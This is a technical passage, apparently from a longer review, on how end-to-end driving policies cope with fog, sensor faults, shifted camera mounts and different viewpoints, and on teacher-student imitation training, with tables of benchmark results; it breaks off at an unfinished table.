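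However, a real car has to estimate depth or segmentation maps from the same foggy image that a colour-image policy would receive. If that image contains no trace of a pedestrian, a map computed from it won't show the pedestrian. Even when a trace remains, a network trained on clear photographs may miss it.

Converting the image into labels can also discard the remaining evidence. If the network gives a faded patch a 55% chance of being road and a 45% chance of being a pedestrian, the class map will show "road", as it would for an empty street. A policy that works from the image might slow down for the faint shape, but the class map contains no sign of it.

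Estimated depth can fail in a similar way. Distant objects usually look pale even on a clear day, so a depth network may learn to treat paleness as a sign of distance. In fog, it could then place a nearby car too far away, which is more dangerous than placing it too close.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such failures under other camera faults. An overexposed band across the image washed out the vehicles in front, damaged the class map and created a false surface in the depth map. On another route, in simulated low light, a policy's segmentation network labelled a gravel shoulder as road, and the car left the carriageway in a bend. Tao and colleagues think the wrong labels contributed to the failure.

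A fair test runs the same routes with three versions of the input: perfect maps from the simulator, maps estimated in clear air and maps estimated in fog. The difference in driving results between the first two measures the effect of the estimator's ordinary error, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of fog.

Later work has mostly kept the idea but changed how policies use it. Many networks now learn to predict depth and classes during training but pass their internal features to the planner, because these retain more information from the image than the predicted maps do. Another approach varies the appearance of training images so much that the policy learns to ignore it. CARLA (2025) added an NVIDIA model in version 0.9.16 that redraws simulator output in different weather and light from a text prompt. *The Constant Eye* used a frozen general-purpose image network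 for the same purpose, without extra driving data. All of these methods help policies handle unfamiliar images, but they don't help when the images lack the information the policy needs.

### Deciding how far to trust each sensor

A car with both a camera and a lidar can rely on whichever is working better, but only if the policy can tell which one that is. Paek and Kong point out in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* that tightly coupled fusion methods assume every sensor keeps working, which makes them vulnerable when one degrades. A sensor may also lose only part of its view, as when mud covers one corner of a camera lens.

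VG-SAF, a system built by Tao and colleagues, estimates reliability separately for each part of each sensor's view. One network takes the camera image and predicts depth and object classes. A second takes the lidar points, arranged on a grid seen from above, and predicts road layout and nearby objects. Each network also outputs an uncertainty V for every cell.

To train these uncertainties, the researchers damaged clean sensor data artificially and recorded how badly each cell had suffered, as a number M from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The target for the uncertainty was

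V_target = V_clean · exp(αM)

With α = 3, the value used for the camera's class map, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its clean uncertainty and a half-damaged one about 4.5 times. This trains the network directly to recognise damage. Otherwise, it would learn only which cells tend to produce errors, and a cell can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the sensor.

VG-SAF then calculates two weights from the uncertainties. The first is a local weight, exp(−ηV), where V is the uncertainty and η is a learned positive number, so the weight is smaller where the uncertainty is higher. The second is an overall trust value for each sensor. It depends on the most reliable quarter of the sensor's view, so mud in one corner doesn't lower trust in the whole camera. The two sensors' trust values sum to one, and neither can fall below 0.15. The system multiplies each sensor's features by both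 weights, merges the results and plans four waypoints.

The lidar grid covers 32 by 32 metres in front of the car. The pedestrian at 50 metres would be outside it, so VG-SAF could detect them only with the camera. With the one-second reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at about 52 km/h needs 32 metres to stop.

### VG-SAF's scores with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues used eight camera faults: complete signal loss, patches of noise, overexposed spots, dirt on the lens, low light, motion blur, ghost images and colour shifts. They also used five lidar faults: jamming, loss of points with distance, a blocked wedge, false points from dust, and measurement noise. They tested the system on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres in length and cover six towns. For each route they picked one camera fault and one lidar fault at random and applied one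 or both to every frame.

The table gives the driving scores, averaged over three runs. TransFuser, the main baseline, uses learned attention weights to combine camera and lidar features but does not estimate damage.

| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
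| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF led TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points. It completed more of each route and had fewer or milder infractions. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 7 points for these two policies. If the runs are independent, none of the three gaps would pass the usual 5% significance test by itself, although all three favour VG-SAF.

The paper has no scores for undamaged sensors, so we can't tell whether VG-SAF lost fewer points to the faults than TransFuser did or is just a better driver that would also lead by ten points with undamaged sensors. The table also lacks a policy that uses only the healthy sensor. When the camera is damaged, for instance, comparing VG-SAF with a lidar-only policy would show what VG-SAF gains by keeping the damaged images.

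It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the weights. VG-SAF was trained on the same kinds of fault as those in the test, though on different routes and with different random seeds. Tao and colleagues say that the baselines used the same training data, but not whether they were also trained with the faults. If they weren't, some of VG-SAF's advantage may come from training on damaged input.

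The researchers tested the weights separately by switching them off and measuring the error of the planned waypoints. With about half of both inputs damaged, the median error was around 1.3 metres without weights, 0.4 with the trust values alone and 0.3 with both weights. But the planner was trained with weighted features. On clean data the average weight is 0.50 for the camera and 0.25 for the lidar, so setting every weight to one makes the features two to four times as large as in training, which could cause errors even with perfect sensors. Retraining the planner without the weights would be a fairer comparison.

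The weights respond much more strongly to lidar damage than to camera damage. Destroying 90% of the lidar data cut the lidar's average weight from 0.25 to 0.01, while the same damage to the camera data cut the camera's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. Low light raised the camera's uncertainty sevenfold but reduced its trust value by just 0.01. When both sensors were damaged together, the camera's weight rose, because the trust values are relative and the lidar's uncertainty had grown more. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two uncertainty scales don't match well.

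The study's evidence about fog is limited mainly by its choice of faults. The lidar fault that represents rain and fog removes more points at greater distances and adds false points near the sensor, but none of the camera faults reduces contrast with distance. The test also picks the camera and lidar faults independently, whereas real fog hides the same distant objects from both sensors at once. A fog fault would be easy to add in CARLA, since the depth camera supplies the distance for every pixel and the damage could be set to M = 1 − t, where t is the transmission.

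All of VG-SAF's results come from simulation. Real recordings could show whether the estimated reliability is right. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded a moving target car with a real camera, lidar and radar in controlled rain and fog, by day and at night. They developed a method that locates the degraded part of each sensor's data and estimates how severe the degradation is.

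### Learning to slow down

VG-SAF also has no direct way to learn to drive more cautiously. Its training examples come from CARLA's autopilot, which uses privileged information, and the correct waypoints stay the same however badly the researchers damage the images. The training loss allows a higher overall uncertainty where VG-SAF can't predict the waypoints well. Tao and colleagues suggest passing this uncertainty to a separate safety controller, which could slow the car. In dense fog, that controller may matter more than further improvements in combining the sensors.

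*E2ETrADS* (Spanogianopoulos and Ahiska, 2026) instead changes the expert that the policy imitates, using a simulated driver whose planner adapts to the weather. The training data comes from both good and bad conditions in CARLA. If the expert slows down in fog, slower driving becomes the training target for foggy images, and the policy can learn caution the same way it learns steering.

E2ETrADS reportedly adjusts its speed and has fewer infractions, missed turns and lane departures than TransFuser in adverse weather. These results can't be used to rank it against VG-SAF, because the E2ETrADS study tested weather and the VG-SAF study tested sensor faults. The improvement over TransFuser may come from the new network or from the more careful expert it was trained on. Training TransFuser on the same expert would show which.

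Slower driving in rain is also harder to assess in CARLA than on a real road. Unless the tester lowers the tyre friction separately, the car brakes as well on a wet road as on a dry one, so the test understates the benefit of a policy that slows down for rain.

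## Moving or tilting the camera on the vehicle

Moving or tilting the camera changes which place on the road each pixel corresponds to. Unlike fog, darkness and sensor faults, it usually doesn't degrade the image. The camera's position changes when a company uses the same policy in an SUV and a small hatchback. Smaller shifts occur when a garage replaces a windscreen or when luggage in the boot tilts the car.

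### From metres to pixels and back

The intrinsics of a camera are its focal length f, measured in pixels, and its image centre (c_x, c_y). The extrinsics are its orientation R and its position m on the vehicle. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it appears at the pixel

u = c_x + f·X/Z, v = c_y + f·Y/Z

To turn a pixel back into a position on the road, software needs the distance Z as well. It then calculates

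p = R·(K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ·Z) + m

where K is the matrix that holds the intrinsics and p is the position in the vehicle's own coordinates.

A single image doesn't contain Z, so a policy has to infer it. On a flat road, it can use how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. By the earlier formula, this is f·h/d pixels, where h is the camera height and d is the distance to the object. A level camera's horizon runs through the image centre, so with f = 1,000, h = 1.5 metres and d = 30 metres, the contact point is 50 pixels below the centre. The table shows where that point appears after each change, and what distance a policy would infer if it still assumed the original camera placement.

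| Change to the camera | Position relative to image centre | Inferred distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 pixels below | 30 m |
| Raised 1.0 m | 83 below | 18 m |
| Lowered 0.7 m | 27 below | 56 m |
| Moved 1.0 m forward | 52 below | 29 m |
| Tilted up 5° | 138 below | 11 m |
| Tilted down 5° | 37 above | None, because the point is above the assumed horizon |
| Focal length cut to 640 pixels | 32 below | 47 m |

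A 5° tilt moves the middle of the image by about 87 pixels, which is more than the 50 pixels that correspond to a distance of 30 metres. Even a 1° tilt changes the inferred distance from 30 metres to 22 or 46, depending on the direction of the tilt. Hard braking can tip a car forward by about 1°, so ordinary recordings contain small tilts that a policy can learn from, but almost no changes in camera height.

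Camera height doesn't affect every distance cue. A car 1.8 metres wide appears 60 pixels wide at 30 metres, however high the camera is. After the camera goes up by a metre, the position of the car's wheels in the image suggests a distance of 18 metres, while its width still suggests 30. The formula doesn't show which cue a network will rely on.

A forward shift is nearly harmless for a front camera, as the formula suggests, but moving a side camera forward by a metre shifts an object three metres away by 333 pixels across the image.

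### The VR-Drive benchmark

Novel view synthesis generates the image a camera would have taken from a place where no camera was. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used it to build a test of moved cameras from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with six cameras around the car. The researchers fitted a 3D model to each of the 150 test sequences and rendered the scenes again with all the cameras shifted. Fitting took more than eight hours per sequence. The five shifts were pitching the cameras by +5° or −10°, raising them 1.0 metre, lowering them 0.7 metres, and moving them 1.0 metre forward. The researchers inspected the results and discarded four poor-quality sequences.

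The test is open-loop. Each table cell gives the mean displacement error in metres, averaged over one-, two- and three-second plans, followed by the collision rate in per cent.

| Cameras | BEV-Planner | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.06 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.06 |
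| Pitch −10° | 0.54 / 0.76 | 1.02 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.11 |
| Height +1.0 m | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 1.46 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.11 |
| Height −0.7 m | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.22 | 1.01 / 0.30 | 1.21 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.26 | 1.27 / 0.31 | 1.57 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.13 |

Moving the cameras a metre forward raised DiffusionDrive's error from 0.57 to 1.57 metres, but VR-Drive's only from 0.60 to 0.72 metres. In one scene with traffic stopped at a signal, DiffusionDrive planned well with the cameras at their original height, but when they were lowered it missed the surrounding vehicles and planned a path into the car in front.

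Ranking planners by displacement error alone would be misleading. BEV-Planner's error hardly changes, probably because it also receives the car's own motion, but its collision rate more than triples at a pitch of −10°. A planner with no camera input has the lowest error in the benchmark, 0.29 metres. The collision rates are also imprecise, since a nuScenes sequence has about 40 annotated frames and 0.1 percentage points corresponds to roughly six frames.

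The simple formula predicts that lowering the camera is more dangerous than raising it, because a lower camera makes obstacles look further away. But VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive all collided more often with raised cameras. These planners use the cameras' calibration to project 3D points into the images, so they don't simply use the old height. The formula measures how much the geometry changes, but it can't predict how a particular network will fail.

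### Training on views that no camera recorded

VR-Drive generates images from new viewpoints during training. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs that a program can render from any camera position. Fitting the blobs to each scene separately would be too slow for training, so a network predicts them from the current images. For each pixel, the network estimates a depth, places a blob at that depth, and predicts the blob's size, orientation, opacity and colour.

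The program then picks a random camera position and renders the scene from it. The planning part of the network receives either the original or the rendered images and is trained to produce the recorded path in both cases. The network thus learns to keep the path in metres the same when the camera moves.

There is no real photograph from the new position to check the rendering against. Cho and colleagues instead render views at neighbouring moments, for which recorded images exist, and reconstruct the original view from the synthesised one.

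Two further parts of the method reduce the effect of poor renderings. A memory bank combines object features from successive frames, which may come from different viewpoints. A distillation step samples 3D points around each confidently detected object, finds their features in both the original and rendered views, and brings the rendered view's features closer to the original's.

Without any of these additions, the same network had a mean error of 0.91 metres over the five shifts and a collision rate of 0.30%. When the network learned to reconstruct the scene but did not plan from the rendered views, the error was 0.90 metres. Planning from those views reduced the error to 0.79 metres, and the full system had an error of 0.68 metres and a collision rate of 0.11%. With the original cameras, the full system's error was also slightly lower than that of the network without the additions.

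The random training positions covered all five of the shifts that Cho and colleagues call "unseen". When the researchers narrowed the training ranges to exclude every test position, the error rose from 0.68 to 0.82 metres, while the collision rate rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%. With these narrower ranges, VR-Drive kept about 40% of its improvement in error over the plain network and nearly 90% of its improvement in collisions. Widening the ranges beyond the test positions changed little, so a developer who doesn't know the next vehicle's exact layout loses almost nothing by training on a wide range.

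### Moved cameras in closed loop

CARLA can render the view from a moved camera directly, without any view synthesis. Cho and colleagues ran closed-loop tests there on a fifth of the Town05 Short routes. These are the driving scores, where "plain network" is VR-Drive without its additions and TCP is an older policy that drives from a front camera:

| Cameras | TCP | Plain network | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
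| Original | 92.7 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Pitch +5° | 70.3 | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| Pitch −10° | 4.7 | 45.7 | 91.3 |
| Height +1.0 m | 88.5 | 48.7 | 98.4 |
| Height −0.7 m | 0.0 | 41.6 | 80.7 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 91.1 | 36.0 | 95.9 |

Moving the camera forward hardly affected TCP's performance, as the geometry of a front camera would suggest, but TCP scored zero with the camera lowered. That zero is worth checking against the camera images, because lowering a camera in a simulator can place it inside the car's body.

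The plain network still completed about 95% of its routes on average when the cameras were moved. Its score fell because it committed more infractions, so route completion alone would not have shown the problem.

VR-Drive scored higher in three shifted camera positions than in the original one. Moving the cameras is unlikely to have improved its driving, so differences of about ten points may well be due to chance on this small set of routes. Averaged over the five shifts, VR-Drive scored 88.3 and the plain network scored 48.3, a much larger difference.

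In *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024) tested layouts that a manufacturer might choose between. They moved three forward-facing cameras and a lidar among four configurations in CARLA and trained the camera-and-lidar policy TransFuser on each. Because CARLA's traffic doesn't repeat exactly, they recorded the training data for all four configurations in a single simulation run.

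Positions close to and above the rear-view mirror gave better driving scores than the centre of the roof or the very high baseline position, which the researchers call impractical. We can therefore infer little from that baseline about a car with cameras behind its windscreen, even without a mismatch between training and test camera positions.

Stelzer and colleagues found that every performance measure fell when the sensor layout in the test differed from the one in training. Training on a mixture of layouts significantly improved the infraction score. Because they moved the cameras and the lidar together, the drop in performance can't be attributed to the cameras alone.

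### When correct calibration causes the failure

A policy might not need training images from extra viewpoints if it already encoded 3D geometry. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested this idea with DA3, a large network trained on general images to estimate depth and other geometry. They added it to World4Drive, a planner that learns to predict how a scene will develop, and trained only on the original nuScenes views.

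Their first change is to the position encoding. For every pixel, the software calculates a 3D position from the estimated depth and the camera's intrinsics and extrinsics, using the equation for p above. It turns that position into a set of sine-wave values, passes them through a small network and adds the result to the image features. World4Drive already did something similar with another depth network, Metric3D, which the researchers replaced with DA3.

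The second change feeds DA3's internal features into the planner through an attention layer. DA3 stays frozen, so training on one camera layout can't overwrite what it has learned.

The table separates the two changes, again with error in metres and collision rate in per cent.

| Cameras | World4Drive | DA3 depth only | DA3 features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.32 |
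| Pitch +5° | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.64 / 0.36 | 1.06 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.21 |
| Height +1.0 m | 1.06 / 1.29 | 4.58 / 4.54 | 0.83 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
| Height −0.7 m | 5.01 / 5.44 | 5.27 / 5.80 | 0.78 / 0.34 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 7.10 / 6.40 | 7.91 / 6.73 | 4.94 / 5.92 | 6.61 / 5.21 |

The internal features account for most of the improvement. They cut the error with lowered cameras from 5.01 metres to 0.78 metres. The new depth estimates alone made World4Drive worse in every position except a pitch of +5°. VR-Drive had a lower collision rate than the combined system on all five shifts, but its error was lower only when the cameras were lowered or moved forward.

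All four versions failed under the forward shift. To find out why, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the shifted images but replaced the true extrinsics in the position encoding with those from training. This lowered the error from 6.61 metres to 5.62 when done for the front and rear cameras, to 1.30 when done for the four side cameras, and to 0.51 when done for all six. With all six replaced, the collision rate was 0.29%, and both the error and the collision rate were about the same as with unmoved cameras.

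So the combined system failed because it had the correct calibration. The true extrinsics moved every 3D position forward by a metre, and the network had not learned to handle such a change because the extrinsics were constant throughout its training. The same rendered pixels produced both 6.61 and 0.51 metres, so the fault in this model lay in how it encoded geometry, not in the pixels.

The side cameras may matter most because they mostly cover a narrow strip beside the car, where a metre is a large change. A front camera covers positions from a few metres to many tens of metres ahead, so an extra metre still falls within the familiar range. Hashimoto and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

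Giving the network the old extrinsics helps diagnose the fault but isn't a safe repair, because the network would place a stopped car a metre from its true position. Displacement error against a recorded path would barely reflect that mistake. The researchers also didn't try the old extrinsics with tilted or raised cameras, where they would distort positions by much more than a metre at long range.

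### Remedies

Image warping is the simplest remedy, because it leaves the policy alone and moves the pixels to where the old camera would have recorded them. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ArbiViewGen*, set out the two usual formulas. If the camera has only rotated, the warp is

H = K₂·R₂·R₁⁻¹·K₁⁻¹

where 1 marks the source camera and 2 the target. This needs no distances and is exact for every object in the scene, so it can undo a known tilt completely, apart from a strip at the edge that the tilted camera didn't record.

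If the camera has changed position, no single formula is correct for every object in the image, so the usual approach is to assume the road is flat. To make an image from a camera at 2.5 metres look like one taken at 1.5 metres, software multiplies each pixel's distance below the horizon by 0.6. This puts the road markings in exactly the right place, but it also makes a car's one-metre-high bonnet look 60 centimetres high without changing its width. Lan and colleagues start from the rotation formula in their own method, assuming that most objects are far away, which is reasonable for a lorry at 80 metres but poor for a cyclist beside the door.

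Training on more viewpoints has the strongest evidence in driving, from VR-Drive and Stelzer and colleagues, but the training can't cover every viewpoint. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examines this problem outside driving. Its policies learn from pairs of views, with an extra training term that rewards consistent actions across each pair. The researchers withheld some camera positions from the middle of each range and others from beyond its edge. In two training runs, the extra term improved success beyond the edge for changes of angle, distance and rotation, but not for every camera factor. Success from the ordinary camera fell in both runs.

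A developer also needs to know when a new vehicle is different enough to need new data. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, propose a measure of the distance between two camera layouts. They pair up the cameras, add the weighted differences in position, orientation and field of view for each pair, average over the pairs, and include a penalty if one layout has more cameras. They tested the measure by replaying identical CARLA scenes with 14 layouts on vehicles including SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy lorry. The distance reliably predicted how difficult the switch between layouts was for object detectors.

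This measure treats opposite shifts alike, although they can affect an image very differently. Raising a camera from 1.5 to 2.2 metres makes a point 30 metres away look about 20 metres away, while lowering it by the same 0.7 metres makes the point look 56 metres away. The experiments also measured detection, not driving.

Camera-parameter conditioning gives the policy the camera's position and lens data as an extra input. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, did this for robot arms by giving the policy a description of the ray through each pixel, which significantly improved performance from new viewpoints. Policies without this input often inferred the camera's position from the static background, and failed when the background or the camera moved. A driving policy might similarly infer the camera's position from the visible edge of the bonnet. Karim,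 Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, gave an indoor robot its camera's focal length, image centre, height and pitch, and varied the cameras during training.

Variation in camera layout is essential during training. Hashimoto and colleagues' system also received the camera parameters, but only from a single layout, so the network could not learn how they relate to the image. Conditioning on camera parameters therefore complements training on several viewpoints but can't replace it.

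A shared 3D representation instead uses the calibration to place image features on a grid in the car's own coordinates. One cell might always cover the road ten metres ahead and two metres to the left. For each cell, the software uses the current extrinsics to find the matching pixels and fetches their features. The network therefore never has to interpret the extrinsics as numbers, and each cell covers the same position relative to the car on every vehicle.

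Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, found that detectors built this way, such as BEVFormer, were the most robust to switching between SUV and subcompact camera positions. The subcompact cameras were closer together and 50 centimetres lower. VAD uses the same kind of grid, and its displacement error also stayed steady in four of the five VR-Drive shifts, though its collision rate more than doubled with raised cameras. Bader and colleagues, however, warn that the learned attention in BEVFormer can be more sensitive to layout changes than other designs. Their layouts also vary the number of cameras and the lenses, which Embacher and colleagues kept constant.

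The last three remedies need accurate calibration when they use it as an input, which Cho and colleagues list as a limitation of VR-Drive. A new car model comes with measured extrinsics, but when a mount is knocked, the camera's new pose hasn't been measured. A useful test would therefore move the camera twice, once with the extrinsics updated and once without.

No remedy can restore parts of the scene that the camera can't see from its new position. If a 1.5-metre-high car is ten metres ahead, a camera mounted at 2.5 metres can see over it to the road from 25 metres onward, while a camera at 1.5 metres or lower can't see any of the road beyond the car.

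### Separating rendering errors from policy failures

When a policy fails on a synthesised view, the cause may be the new geometry or a rendering error, such as a smeared car, that no real camera would record. According to Lan and colleagues, the renderings are imperfect because a recording car drives along one path, so its cameras capture each object from few angles, and because there is no real image from the new position to correct the result.

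Re-rendering the original view is a sensible first check. If a policy drives equally well on the recorded photographs and on renderings from the same camera position, the rendering method causes few problems at that position. Embacher and colleagues do this to judge image quality before they generate new views.

But passing this check doesn't guarantee good images from other camera positions. Embacher and colleagues worked in CARLA, where they could compare each synthesised view with the true one. Their best method scored 28.4 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy for the original view and 25.5 for the lowered cameras, so the mean squared pixel error nearly doubled. One family of methods fitted the recorded views closely, but when the camera moved it distorted the shapes of other vehicles, which a policy has to avoid.

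In a simulator, a tester can separate the effect of moving the camera from the effect of synthesising the shifted view. The tester runs the policy on three views: the original, the shifted view as CARLA renders it, and the same shifted view synthesised from the original cameras. The difference between the first two results is the effect of the viewpoint, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the synthesis.

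VR-Drive's results partly support both explanations. The plain network lost 28 points in CARLA, where the images had no synthesis errors, so viewpoint alone can cause serious failures. On nuScenes, however, VR-Drive had trained on images made by Gaussian splatting, while its competitors had trained only on photographs. Some of its lead there may come from that exposure to rendered images. Training a competitor on re-rendered original views, with no camera shift, would show how much of the lead it explains.

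On real recordings, Lan and colleagues check their images by projecting coloured lidar points into the new view, which gives them a sparse set of true pixels. These can reveal a car in the wrong place, but leave gaps wherever the lidar recorded nothing. The best reference would come from a car carrying two complete sets of cameras. Embacher and colleagues knew of no public dataset recorded this way. The closest they found, WayveScenes101, has 101 driving scenes and one extra, forward-facing camera for checking synthesised views.

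## First-person, third-person and top-down views

The tests in the previous section moved the camera by at most a metre. In a simulator, a tester can also put the camera several metres behind the car or high above the road, where an ordinary car couldn't carry it. According to *MetaDrive* (2021), MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator for reinforcement learning, allows colour and depth cameras anywhere in the scene. CARLA also allows this.

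A first-person view comes from a camera on the ego vehicle, the car that the policy drives. A third-person view comes from a chase camera, which follows the car from behind and above, as in many racing games. A top-down, or bird's-eye, view shows the road from overhead.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is driving towards a 2.5-metre-high van parked at the right-hand kerb. The van's traffic-facing side is 2 metres to the right of the car's camera. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is waiting to cross, one metre beyond the front of the van and half a metre closer to the kerb than that side. The chase camera is 6 metres behind the car's camera and 4 metres above the road. The overhead camera looks straight down from 50 metres above the car.

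| | Camera on the car | Chase camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Hidden until 5 m away | Hidden until the car's camera has passed them | Visible from far back |
| Ego vehicle | At most the edge of the bonnet | Seen from behind, covering part of the lane | Seen from above, with its position in the lane |
| Distance | Inferred from size and position below the horizon | Inferred in the same way, from a point 6 m behind | The same number of pixels per metre everywhere on the road |
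| Road beyond the van | Partly hidden | Visible over low cars, partly hidden by the van | Visible to the edge of the image |

A camera can see the pedestrian past the corner of the van only when it is within 4 metres of that corner. When the car's own camera is 4 metres from the corner, the pedestrian is 5 metres away. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 14 km/h or less. The chase camera doesn't see the pedestrian until it reaches the same point, when the car's own camera is already a metre past the pedestrian. The chase camera is higher, but the van is too tall for it to see over to someone standing so close behind.

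Switching between these views changes the image much more than moving the camera to a new mounting position does. A camera mounted on the car at a height of 1.5 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shows the road between 20 and 40 metres ahead as about 38 pixels. An overhead camera with a scale of 10 pixels per metre shows the same stretch as 200 pixels, and its image has no horizon for judging distance.

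The chase view also shows the ego vehicle itself. A policy trained on this view could judge its lane position from where the car appears in the image. It could also learn to brake whenever the car's brake lights are on, which would match the recorded driving very well but be useless for deciding when to start braking. The first-person view contains neither cue.

Image warping can't accurately turn one camera's view into another's, because it distorts everything that stands above the road and can't reveal a pedestrian who was hidden from the original camera. So there is no reason to assume a policy trained on one view will work on another.

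### Three meanings of "top-down"

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 studies that use CARLA and lists bird's-eye views among the inputs, alongside colour images and lidar. A bird's-eye view can be a rendered image, a drawn map or an estimate from the car's sensors, and fog affects each differently.

Fog fades a rendered top-down image because the virtual camera is above the road. With 100 metres of visibility, a camera 50 metres up records about 14% of the contrast of a lane line 10 metres ahead of the car, while the car's own camera records 68%. The overhead camera also loses contrast almost uniformly across the road, because every part of the road is at least 50 metres away from it. A fog test that uses this view therefore doesn't reproduce what a car's camera would record.

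A drawn map comes directly from the simulator's state. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses a map with separate channels for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and red, yellow and green lights. It covers 64 by 64 metres at 5 pixels per metre. The map is privileged input because fog has no effect on it and it shows even a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

An estimated top-down view is one that a network computes from the car's own sensors, such as the grids in BEVFormer and VAD. *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) computes one from three or six cameras. Fog in the camera images affects this view. Even in clear air, a pedestrian hidden behind a van is missing from it unless a sensor detected them earlier.

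A claim that top-down input makes a policy robust to fog therefore means little until the reader knows which of these the policy received.

### Teaching a camera policy with a privileged expert

A real car can't use the drawn map, but the map can help train a policy that drives from cameras. In teacher-student training, an expert with privileged input, such as the map, chooses the actions, and a student learns to reproduce them from sensor data.

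*Learning by Cheating* does this in two stages. The teacher learns to predict waypoints from the map by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The researchers shift and rotate the map during training, so the teacher also learns how to return to its lane. The student then receives the image I from one front camera and the car's speed v, and training minimises

‖T(f(I, v)) − f*(M, v)‖₁

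where f is the student, f* is the teacher and M is the map. T converts the student's waypoints from image pixels to map positions. It depends on the camera's position and intrinsics, so it has to change if the camera moves.

A recorded driver shows only one action for each situation, but the teacher can give an action for any state the student reaches and for every navigation command. The student can therefore drive during training, make mistakes and learn the correction for each one, which reduces the covariate shift described earlier. The student was the first policy to succeed on every task in the original CARLA benchmark, although that benchmark didn't count collisions as failures. On a later benchmark that did, it improved on the previous best by 18 percentage points in the hardest dense-traffic condition.

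*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) kept the top-down map but trained its teacher, Roach, with reinforcement learning.

The method's weakness is that the teacher can react to things the student can't see, such as a pedestrian behind the parked van. Suppose one van in fifty hides a pedestrian. The teacher sees that pedestrian on the map and brakes, but passes the other 49 vans at normal speed, while the student's images look the same in all fifty cases. The loss above measures absolute distance, which is minimized by predicting the median, so the student learns to pass every van at normal speed. With a squared error it would learn the average, a path at most 2% shorter. A teacher that couldn't see behind vans might slow down a little at each one, and the student could copy that.

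### LEAD's three gaps between expert and student

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied this mismatch systematically in *LEAD*, a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. They started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that predicts collisions from the exact positions and motion of other road users. Their student was TransFuser++, the camera-and-lidar policy from the work-zone tests, which they call TFv5. They identified three gaps, or "asymmetries", between expert and student, and changed one or the other to narrow each gap.

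The visibility gap occurs when the expert reacts to something the student's sensors don't show. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users outside the student's camera view, with limits that depend on the weather and time of day. It obeys only traffic lights that the camera can see. Because speed-limit signs aren't always visible, it also matches the typical speed of nearby traffic when that is below the speed limit. The paper's opening figure illustrates the gap with a hidden road user, but the rules in the main text describe the camera's field of view and don't explain how the expert treats someone behind a van.

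The uncertainty gap comes from the expert's perfect measurements. An expert that knows an oncoming car's exact speed can turn across the road with very little room, but a student that copies the manoeuvre from images may misjudge it. LEAD therefore brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it doesn't predict a collision, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The student learns this caution by imitation, as in *E2ETrADS*.

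The intent gap arises because the expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single target point, which may be far away or in the next lane. The student often steered straight for this point and ignored traffic or obstacles in between. Nguyen and colleagues removed a small network near the output that had given the target too much influence, and fed the target in earlier, together with the scene features. They then gave the student the previous, current and next targets instead of one.

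The table shows the student's driving score after each change, with the amount of training data held constant. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
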